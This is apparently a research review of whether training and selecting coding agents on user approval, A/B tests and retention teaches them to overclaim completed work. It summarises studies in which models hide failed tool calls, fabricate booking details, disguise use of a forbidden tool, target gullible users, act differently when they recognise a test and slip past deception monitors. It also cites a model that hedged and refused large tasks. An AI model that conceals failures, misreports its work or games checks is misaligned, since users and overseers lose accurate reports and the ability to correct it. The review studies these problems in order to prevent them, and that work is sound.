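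Honesty has a larger place in the execution-error category, which includes whether the agent's claims about checking its work are accurate and whether it admits the limits of its abilities. On the first item, an agent scores 1 if it claims completion without checking, and 0 if its claim contradicts the evidence. Under the instructions, the judge shouldn't penalise an agent heavily for incomplete work if it says what it checked and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The 13.9% gain in this category is therefore more relevant to completion reports than the larger gain in communication, though the team doesn't publish scores for the individual items.

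These results are evidence against the claim that training on user feedback must make reports less honest. If overclaims had become much worse, the execution-error score would probably have fallen. The judge was also better able to detect overclaims than the one that labelled the conversations, because it could compare the agent's claims with the logs and test results.

The scores still come from an AI judge, on benchmark tasks where no real user read the reports. The two models also failed on different tasks. The model trained with span-level KTO solved more, so the tasks it failed were probably harder on average. That makes its higher scores more impressive, but the size of the gain harder to interpret.

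Several features of the study may have kept it from rewarding overclaims. The users were senior engineers, who probably notice many faults. Praise was rare, and moving on to another request didn't count as praise. The model was also trained on fixed records, so training never tested whether users would believe a new wording. A company that trains repeatedly on live reactions and counts the next request as success could get a different result.

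### Learning from what the user said

Reducing a complaint to a label discards most of its information. If the user writes "you should have told me that two tests were failing", training on a negative label makes the whole response less likely without showing what a better one would look like.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, try to use both the verdict and the correction. Their judge votes several times on whether the user's reply, or a tool's output, shows that the agent's last action succeeded. The majority vote of +1, 0 or −1 becomes a reward. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, rewrites it as a short hint. The system then shows the hint to the same model and records how this changes the probability of each token. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so that it learns to respond as if it had already received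 the hint. The total loss adds the two parts:

*w*₁ × loss from the vote + *w*₂ × loss from the hint,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each part counts.

This could be valuable for completion reports. After the complaint about the two failing tests, the hint could make a sentence disclosing them more likely without affecting the good code. But this works only if the user has found out that the tests fail. Wang and colleagues report that their system adapted to a user's preferences within about 10 sessions, but the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show what real users would miss.

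*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a similar method that doesn't use a separate hint. The method shows the model the user's actual follow-up message and trains it towards the response it would have given if it had seen that message first. Training on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making other abilities worse.

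Liu and colleagues had less success with the same collection. They asked GPT-4o-mini to revise answers in response to users' objections, and trained two small models on the revised answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests. On a test of short questions, one of the models, Vicuna, scored 6.86 after training on the revised answers and 6.19 after training on the answers to random requests. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, training on the revised answers lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.38, while training on the answers to random requests raised it to 28.74.

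One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench's requests are clear and complete. A model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow such instructions less closely.

Another experiment used KTO with only positive and negative labels, and the results were mixed. In one of the two collections, many of the positive replies came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. A company wouldn't want to reward those responses, even though they did satisfy the users.

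### When the judge misses the correction

How researchers measure improvement may partly explain the disappointing result. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to difficult requests and had a language model introduce an error into each. One kind of error removed a crucial detail and hid the gap, much as an agent might leave out a step without saying so. The same model and a smaller one then tried to repair the answers, with or without feedback from a simulated user.

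| Repairing model | Data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback clearly helped with the planted errors. Yet a strong AI judge comparing the larger model's two repairs preferred the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Some of those choices were reasonable, because both repairs often fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the repair made with feedback had worked. The judge chose that repair in 54.6% of these cases for planted errors and 34% for real conversations.

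The figures for real conversations are less certain. Another AI judge decided whether each repair had worked, and its agreement with a human check was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for planted errors, on the scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment also tested repairs to single answers and didn't train a model on the feedback.

Even so, the planted errors show that an AI judge can prefer a polished but wrong answer. A builder who uses such a judge to decide whether training on user replies worked could discard a useful method or keep one that improved only the presentation. Qwen's behaviour scores need a human check for the same reason, although its judge used a detailed rubric and may not have this weakness.

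Many complaints also don't show what other users want. In the real conversations, a language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who made the same request. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

### Learning from the code users leave

Echo, the Tencent system, trains on developers' final code, so it doesn't have to interpret their messages. Dong and colleagues built their main training set from 50,000 examples, collected from a product that more than 10,000 Tencent Cloud developers used each day. The acceptance rate rose by ten percentage points over five months, as the team improved how it extracted and filtered the examples. The share of code that came from the tool rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

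The gain also appeared among users outside Tencent, whose acceptance rate was 37.55% with Echo and 25.01% with a model trained on ordinary code examples. Echo is therefore unlikely to have learned only the habits of Tencent's own developers.

Some examples taught the model to suggest nothing, because the developer had left the gap empty. With 50,000 examples, the best mix had one empty example for every ten with code. A higher share of empty examples made the model too reluctant to offer suggestions.

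Final code can still be a poor training example. Dong and colleagues warn that developers sometimes settle for a quick workaround, and Echo can't always distinguish the workaround from the solution they would have preferred. Faults the developer never noticed would also enter the training data unless the automated quality checks caught them.

Echo has so far worked only on code completion. For agents, Dong and colleagues want to learn from the whole sequence of file changes that led to the finished work. They expect this to be difficult when a job lasts days or weeks, because the system must work out which of the agent's many proposals contributed to the code the developer finally kept.

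## Choosing versions by A/B tests and retention

A company that never trains on ratings, edits or replies can still end up with an agent that overclaims if it uses those signals to choose which version users get.

### The selection loop

The process usually goes like this:

1. Developers build several variants of the model, prompt or harness.
2. The software randomly assigns users or conversations to the variants.
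3. Analysts compare the groups on metrics such as keep rate, ratings and waiting time.
4. The company ships the winner.
5. Developers build new variants of the winner and start again.

Developers can change how an agent reports its work without intending to. Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, hedging that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced this by adjusting the prompt. Users probably benefited, but a prompt that discourages hedging could also make the agent less likely to mention that 6 files still need work. Some of the metrics in Cursor's A/B tests, such as token use and the number of tool calls, couldn't detect that.

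A variant can also improve both the work and its appearance. In one A/B test, Chen and colleagues compared a version of OpenHands that showed users its task list with one that didn't. Users rated the version with the list 3.1% higher. The version without it was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user, so planning seems to have improved the work. But watching an agent mark tasks as done may also make the job look more complete, and it's impossible to tell from the ratings how much each effect contributed.

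### The best of eight

Suppose a variant's measured gain is the sum of two parts. One is its true value to users, and the other is a presentation effect, meaning whatever moves the metric only because the work looks better. In this invented example, both follow a bell curve around zero and are independent of each other. True value has a standard deviation of 1 and the presentation effect has a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the measured gain is then

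√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24.

The highest of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected measured gain is 1.42 × 2.24, or about 3.2. True value contributes one fifth of the variance, so it also accounts for one fifth of this gain, or about 0.6, and presentation accounts for the other 2.5 or so. A company that could measure true value directly would gain 1.42 by picking the best of the same eight variants.

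Larger samples don't solve this. If the test is small enough to add random error with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's expected measured gain is 4.3, of which 0.5 is true value, 1.9 is presentation and 1.9 is random error. With enough users, the random error disappears, but the presentation effect rises to 2.5 because the company can identify the best-looking variant more reliably. Random assignment doesn't remove the effect either, since the variant did cause the higher number. Users liked the GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B tests, and that may have been a reliable sign that people liked it.

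Some differences between projects average out when a test includes enough projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that in one open-source project, 17.2% of the lines from supervised agents later changed, compared with 93.2% of the human lines. In another project, 73.3% of the agent lines changed, compared with 1.3% of the human lines, though the agent figure covers only 30 lines. The result of a test with a few large customers could therefore depend on which projects landed in which group.

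If the gains from each round of the loop simply add up, five rounds raise true value by about 3.2 and presentation by about 12.7. In practice, the gains in presentation would probably run out sooner, because there is a limit to how finished a report can sound and users learn to discount polish.

The calculation also assumes that a variant's true value and its presentation are independent. Developers might make an agent seem faster and more confident by having it skip checks, and then better-looking variants would tend to be worse. With these standard deviations, the winner is on average worse than the version it replaces if the correlation between true value and presentation is below −0.5.

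### What a user's return adds

Retention is the share of users still using a product after a set time. For business customers, the nearest equivalent is renewing a seat, a paid licence for one employee. Retention can reflect a failure that someone discovers days after the agent called the work finished. It can also reflect lost trust, which a reward based on one session doesn't measure.

Suppose 70% of users who believe an overclaim about an unfinished job return the next month, compared with 50% of those who discover the overclaim and 62% of those who get a candid partial report. The overclaim then retains fewer users than the candid report if more than 40% of users discover it. If 60% discover it, for example, the overclaim retains 58% of users. However long the company waits, though, it still counts returning users who never find out as successes.

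The difference is also hard to detect. If only a quarter of users have an unfinished job, a gap of 4 percentage points among them becomes 1 point across all users. If about 60% of users return, a test would need roughly 38,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that 1-point gap.

The test also has to keep each user on one version. Chen and colleagues assigned a version to each conversation, so the same person could use several. That works for ratings given right after the work, but if someone who used several versions leaves, nobody can tell which one made them leave.

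### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, ran an early experiment with retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot wrote several replies each time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights didn't change, so the experiment selected between replies rather than between versions of the chatbot.

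They tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
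|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so that difference is probably real. Irvine and colleagues normally ran a retention test only if a new reward model beat the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, they would not have tested the second reward model for retention, and would not have learned that it was better than the first at bringing users back.

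Waiting time also affected the results. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster version can win an A/B test without giving better answers. This is one reason to be careful with Composer 1.5's results.

The paper is unfinished in places, with some figures still marked "X". Its experiment used a small model that predates today's coding agents, and people returned to Chai to be entertained, which doesn't require correct answers. The experiment shows that retention and a same-day metric can favour different versions, but it can't show that retention favours the more accurate one.

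*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long conversations tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and heavy users who had long conversations may have wanted different things from those who had many.

### Why programmers stay or leave

The most detailed recent evidence on coding tools comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined which of the company's engineers kept using Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot. They counted engineers as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use.

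| Engineer's situation | Change in odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager used it | +66% |
| Created at least two pull requests a week beforehand | +31% |
| Direct manager used it | +22% |
| Already used Copilot in a code editor | −12% to −15% |

Each figure compares these engineers with others who had no such colleagues, pull requests, manager or prior use. None of these four factors measures how well the agent did its work. The figures don't prove that colleagues persuade each other to stay, since similar people often work together. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers who already used Copilot in an editor had a familiar tool to go back to. If so, people may stay or leave because of what other tools they have, whether the agent is good or poor.

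Employers can also choose the tool for their engineers. Shortly after the study period ended in April 2026, Microsoft announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and told them to move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues stopped their analysis before the move because those engineers would have looked like people who had chosen Copilot CLI themselves.

Changes to prices and plans have similar effects. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described a test in April 2026 in which Anthropic removed Claude Code from its Pro plan, apparently for 2% of new sign-ups. Someone who lost access might cancel even if they were happy with every completion report.

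Rival products also make retention harder to interpret. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, found that 54.3% of people who cancelled Cursor had a direct Claude subscription in spring 2026, compared with 49.6% of those who kept paying for Cursor. The gap could be chance, since the sample included only 324 cancellers. A year earlier, though, cancellers had been less likely than the others to have a Claude subscription, at 19.4% against 26%. Some cancellers may have left because Claude improved or because they didn't want to pay for both products.

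People keep using AI out of habit, but not necessarily the same product. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that 57% used AI assistants daily in the first survey and 61% in the second, but the tools they used changed considerably between the two. Switching costs, however, can keep customers on the same product. The venture capital firm a16z argues that customers who invest heavily in building around one model effectively lock themselves into it.

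In an A/B test, random assignment spreads these influences evenly across the groups, so they don't systematically favour one version. They still make the test less sensitive, because someone whose employer requires a tool will come back whether or not it misled them. They are a bigger problem when a company compares retention across months or products, or uses a user's return as a reward for particular sessions.

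The manager who renews a seat may also never read the agent's reports, and could reasonably look at output instead. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. But a team can merge a pull request before anyone notices what is missing from it, so renewals based on the number of merged pull requests can still reward unfinished work.

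### When CursorBench agrees with live metrics

Because live tests are slow, companies also run offline tests, which give the agent fixed tasks without any users. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor builds its offline test, CursorBench. A tool takes code that Cursor's engineers have committed and finds the request that led an agent to write it. Each task pairs a realistic request, usually short and somewhat vague, with a solution that an engineer kept. AI agents grade new attempts at the task. Cursor replaces tasks every few months as developers start using agents for different work.

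According to Jain, CursorBench's model rankings match Cursor's live metrics more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Cursor also uses live tests to catch versions whose output looks correct to a grader but seems worse to developers. This is a sensible check on the grader, since benchmark scores and user ratings don't always agree. When Chen and colleagues compared differences in user ratings with differences on seven public benchmarks, the correlation was 0.66 for one pair of models and −0.18 for another. Each correlation is based on only seven points, so neither is precise.

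But two measures can agree because they are wrong in the same way. Suppose that in the example with eight variants, an offline grader reads the completion reports and presentation sways it exactly as it sways users. The offline and live scores would match perfectly, yet each would correlate only 0.45 with true value. Cursor looks for consistent movement across several live metrics instead of relying on one. This helps when the metrics have different flaws, but a false report that users believe can improve their ratings, replies and keep rate together.

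If two versions of an agent write equally good code but one overstates what it has done, a grader that checks only the code will score them the same. The choice then depends on the live metrics, which may favour the version that overclaims. CursorBench also covers how agents interact with users, which could include whether their reports are accurate, but Jain's post gives results only for correctness.

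Judging a benchmark by how well it agrees with live metrics can make a better benchmark look worse. If users miss most of an assistant's false reports, a benchmark that penalises those reports will rank versions differently from the live metrics. A team that assumes the live metrics are right might then remove the penalty to make the rankings agree.

Finding a shared mistake requires examining the work itself. Anthropic reports in a guide to testing agents that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the grading, including answers marked wrong for rounding. After Anthropic fixed them and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic also warns in the guide that A/B tests reveal little about why a metric changed unless someone can read the transcripts. If a new version's live metrics rise while its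 offline correctness score stays flat, it makes sense to start by reading its completion reports.

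## Experiments that train on user approval and measure false claims of success

Completion reports can show that a new version overclaims more, but not that the product signal caused the increase. To establish the cause, researchers have to train a model on user approval and compare its claims before and after training. Williams and colleagues did this in 2024 with simulated users, including some who couldn't see that a booking tool had failed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Both teams used models much weaker than those in today's coding agents.

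### A booking that fails out of sight

Every conversation in the booking task opens with a user who wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The agent asks for details, the user supplies them, and the agent calls a tool, which always returns an error. The agent then has to write its next message. Another language model generated 12,800 of these openings, so the agent had to learn a general way of responding.

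The user sees neither the tool call nor the error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, plays the user and also rates the agent's messages from 1 to 10. Its rating instructions include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." The agent in the main experiment starts as a copy of the same model.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The current agent talks to a batch of simulated users.
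2. The training program ranks the conversations by rating. The top sixteenth count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. KTO uses these labels to update the agent.
4. The updated agent starts the next batch.

Williams and colleagues trained the model until its ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version, since a company would probably pick that one.

Before training, the agent handled almost all failed bookings properly. Within a few training cycles, it was hiding them, mainly by telling users that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk them out of the trip (for example, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather), or continuing to ask for details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

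Only the false claim of a successful booking is an overclaim. The other tactics hide the failure without claiming success, so a builder who checked messages only for false claims would miss them.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the main model. It could also spread between tasks. Williams and colleagues describe a model that learned to lie consistently about bookings after being trained only to advise users about risky choices. An agent might therefore learn to misreport its work from approval it received on a different task.

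### What the setup made easy

The agent's instructions were to give users a great experience, and they included a statement that users wouldn't know about an error unless the agent mentioned it. This probably made concealment easier to discover by chance than it would be in a product whose instructions require an accurate report.

But the same instructions barred the agent from giving any ticket details that hadn't come from a successful tool call. After training, it typically made such details up. Training on approval overrode an explicit instruction, so builders may not be able to prevent false reports with a line in the prompt alone.

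The tool also failed every time, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it would. The booking agent had no way to complete the job, whereas a coding agent can often earn approval by fixing the problem. But a coding agent rewarded for truthful reports of success could also learn a general habit of claiming success, and the booking agent couldn't learn it that way because it had no successes to report.

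In a separate test, Williams and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before replying. In one example, the original model wrote a plan to apologise for the inconvenience caused by the error. After training, it wrote a plan to leave the error out, on the grounds that mentioning it was "not helpful". Such reasoning may not reflect what determines the reply, but it suggests that an auditor who reads an agent's reasoning could find a reassuring excuse instead of an admission.

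### Safety data and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies to the training data. They report that this made little difference in a simulated therapy task, in which users want the chatbot to encourage habits such as gambling or drug use, even when the added data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could have underestimated the problem. The therapy result doesn't show how the same data would affect false claims about bookings.

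Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove problematic conversations before each update. In the booking task, they showed the judge the failed tool call, told it that the user could not see the call, and gave hiding errors as an example of deception. With this filter, the agent stopped learning to claim false successes, but it learned to steer users away from booking, and the judge did not remove many of those conversations. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that trained the agent against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them, and none was clearly the best across the tasks.

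Steering could be even harder to detect in coding. In the library move, an agent that can't convert the last 6 files might advise the user to leave them on the old library for stability. That could be sound advice or a way to avoid admitting failure. Comparing the agent's factual claims with its logs might reveal nothing wrong.

A longer reward window wouldn't necessarily help either. Williams and colleagues expect users to eventually discover a false booking, perhaps when they arrive at the hotel. But a user who had decided not to travel would have no reason to find out that the tool had failed.

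### Targeting 2% of users

The therapy task also showed that a model can learn to mislead a small minority of users. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, and the notes it received described them as gullible or overly dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In another version, half the users rewarded encouragement, and their notes differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to use that difference too, even though it didn't describe a relevant weakness.

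Williams and colleagues didn't run this comparison on bookings, where none of the users could see the error. A coding agent could conceivably learn which users rarely run the tests and overclaim only to them, but that is an inference from a very different task. Such behavior could be missed in an average over all users.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF usually trains a policy to raise a reward model's score.

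For their reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. They trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots.

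In the programming task, the model wrote short Python programs. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The model was therefore trained on an imitation of a quick human check, not on actual approval.

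Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per question, while programmers had ten and could run the code with their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
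|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier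 model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator could easily see that it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. So the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have made the errors so convincing.

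The earlier comparison of an overclaim with a candid report treated the noticing rate as fixed, but it can fall during training. Evaluators withheld approval from 70.4% of wrong programs before training and from only 52.1% afterwards. If users noticed failures at those rates and the break-even rate were 60%, a candid report would receive more reward at the start of training and an overclaim would receive more by the end. A company that measured the noticing rate only before training would miss this change.

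But the programs came without completion reports, so the code itself fooled the evaluators. The arguments in the reading task are closer to a completion report because they contain a claim of success and evidence for it. Some of that evidence, including statistics and quotations, was made up, and evaluators found the trained model's fabrications more convincing than the earlier model's.

### Later experiments with newer models

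*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial follow-up with newer but still small models. In one task, agents answer questions using a search tool, but also have access to a forbidden tool that gives away the correct answers. Li and colleagues trained the agents to maximise task success, then measured how often they used the forbidden tool and how often they passed off its output as ordinary web search results.

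In another task, the agent plays a professional who has a hidden motive or has made a mistake nobody else knows about. A user then asks about it. A reward model scores the reply, and a separate language model judges whether it is deceptive. The table shows each rate before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool | Disguised its use | Deceptive role-play replies |
|---|---|---|---|
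| Gemma 3 4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 88.3% → 93.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 69.0% → 30.9% |

Cheating became almost universal, but lying about it remained much rarer. This makes sense because a correct answer earned the reward whether or not the agent disguised its source. Even so, disguised cheating rose from almost nothing, with no apparent reward for the disguise.

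The role-play results don't repeat the 2024 pattern. Deception rose slightly in one model, fell slightly in another and more than halved in the largest. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks, but that is true only of the use of the forbidden search tool. The role-play figures also have wide uncertainty ranges, so the smaller changes may mean little. Still, the results show that training on a reward model's approval doesn't always make a model more deceptive.

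Li and colleagues also tested a fixed monitor that penalised deception. For the smaller Qwen model, disguised use of the forbidden tool was 24.0% with this monitor and 7.4% without it, similar to the result with the filter in the booking task. The other two models disguised their use less often with the monitor. When they kept training the monitor alongside the agent, disguised use fell to zero in all three models.

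Reinforcement learning can also make models less deceptive over several turns of conversation, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes. The Qwen team's behaviour scores also improved after training on real engineers' replies, which is encouraging.

### From the experiments to coding tools

Unlike the simulated users, programmers can run the code, which should expose the simplest overclaims. Running it helps much less when the user's tests don't cover the failure. The programming evaluators could run every program, and they still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after training. The 2024 results are therefore most relevant to failures that ordinary testing doesn't catch, such as a missing permission check or a rarely used feature that doesn't work. The study paid its evaluators to find errors, but they weren't working on their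 own projects, so real users could notice more or fewer failures than they did.

The simulated users' instructions also made them dislike errors, so an agent had little chance of winning approval by reporting one honestly. The booking experiment shows that an agent can learn to hide bad news when users disapprove of it, but it can't show how strongly programmers disapprove.

### The missing experiment

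A direct test would be to train the same coding agent with and without a product signal, then give both versions jobs with planted failures. Meta's experiment with Love reactions compared different weights on a signal but didn't measure factual accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared weak and accurate rewards but didn't study completion reports. A builder could combine these designs by training three versions from the same starting model, on the same jobs and for the same number of updates.

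| Version | Reward | What users know when they react |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | Hidden tests of the code | |
| Approval | Hidden tests and users' reactions | What the product normally shows them |
| Informed approval | Hidden tests and users' reactions | The same, plus an independent audit of the work |

The third version separates two possible causes of overclaiming. If only the ordinary approval version overclaims more than the tests-only version, the likely cause is that its users couldn't see the failures. If both approval versions overclaim more, users may be rewarding a confident tone even when they know about the failures.

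The training jobs should be realistic and hard enough that the agent leaves many of them unfinished. The agent's instructions shouldn't mention what users can see. During training, users should react only to failures the agent makes by itself. They should work on copies of their projects so that a convincing false report does no lasting damage.

The planted failures should go in the final test and could be modeled on those in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Guo and colleagues built 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources of information, and gave them to 11 language models. The agents typically concealed their failures, for example by guessing results or fabricating files, and instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. The study tested existing models, so its results don't show whether training on approval contributed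 to the concealment.

For a coding agent, the obstacles could include a file it has no permission to edit, an outside service that is down, and a test that it cannot make pass. The set should include:

- failures that appear as soon as someone runs the program
- failures that only a close inspection would reveal
- failures that the agent could fix with more work
- jobs without a planted failure, to catch a version that has learned to hedge about everything

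Some of the jobs must be impossible. Otherwise, a better version would finish the easy jobs and leave only the hard ones unfinished, so its reports on unfinished work couldn't be compared with a weaker version's. The agent's log should also show clear evidence of most failures, so the builder can tell a false report from an honest mistake.

Graders who don't know which version they are reading should score the work and the report separately. They can use hidden tests to score the work. To score the report, they should check each claim against the log and the files, then record whether the agent disclosed the planted failure, left it out, claimed success, or tried to talk the user out of the requirement. The main result is the share of impossible jobs that end in an overclaim.

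It would also help to compare what users think of each version with what it is worth. Let *J*₀ be a version's average score from users who see only what the product shows them, and *J* its average score on the same scale from people who have read the audit. The difference, Δ = *J*₀ − *J*, is the evaluation error. Li and colleagues restate an earlier result about this error. If version B looks best to users but version A is truly best, then

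Δ(B) − Δ(A) ≥ *J*(A) − *J*(B).

For B to score at least as high as A, users must overrate B relative to A by at least as much as B is worse. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, but users score A at 0.5. Users underrate A by 0.1, so B can match its score only if they overrate B by at least 0.1, which makes the two errors differ by at least the 0.2 gap in worth. If the approval version has a much larger evaluation error than the tests-only version, its higher ratings partly reflect that error rather than better work.

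The builder needs to repeat training several times for each version, because two runs with the same reward can produce models that behave differently. Suppose the overclaim rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With five runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, however many jobs the final test contains. A difference of 2 points would be impossible to distinguish from chance, while one of 10 points would be clear. With about 1,100 impossible jobs per run, a comparison of two individual runs would usually detect a rise in the overclaim rate from 20% to 25%.

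A cheaper first stage could use simulated users. The builder could let them notice 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of failures, instead of hiding every failure, and train a separate agent at each rate. If candid reports get approval 40% of the time and a discovered overclaim counts as one ordinary negative signal, overclaims should become more common when users notice fewer than 60% of failures. If they also become more common at 70% or 90%, this simple calculation is missing something important, which the builder should identify before asking real developers to take part.

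## Tracing overclaims in deployed agents to their cause

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who finds a deployed agent overclaiming has to infer from its reports what training produced them. Developers made most of the newest measurements, which suggest that overclaims are becoming rarer.

### The newest measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests relevant to completion reports. Both compare Astra, released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Coding Deception, a model fails if its final message on a coding task misleads the user, for instance by reporting a check it never ran or falsely claiming that work is continuing in the background. In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and the model fails if its final message doesn't disclose this. OpenAI's launch announcement,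 *GPT-6 Astra*, adds a test of misleading claims about the model's capabilities.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Deception | Misleading final message | 4 times Astra's rate |
| Broken search tool | Not admitting that search was unavailable | 77.8% vs 1.6% |
| Claims about capabilities | Misleading claim about what the model can do | 12.2% vs 4.2% |
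| Replayed coding tasks | Any low-severity misbehaviour, including overclaims | 19.46% vs 13.62% |

The first two tests don't measure how often users encounter overclaims, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent it. The ratios are also unstable, because Astra fails so rarely that a few more failures change them a great deal. OpenAI first reported that the older model failed the search test 10 times as often as Astra. The rates in the table, published after OpenAI slightly updated the test, put the ratio at nearly 50.

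The replayed tasks are closer to ordinary work than the tests designed to provoke dishonesty. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor labelled any misbehaviour by type and severity. Low-severity flags fell by 30%, a much smaller improvement than in the provocation tests. An unknown share of those flags were for overclaims.

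Even that fall is hard to interpret. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's overclaims. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and the older model in 2.8%. A model that recognises a test might report more carefully than it would to a real user. Excluding the tasks where a model showed this awareness didn't weaken OpenAI's result for severe misbehaviour, but overclaims are usually classed as low-severity.

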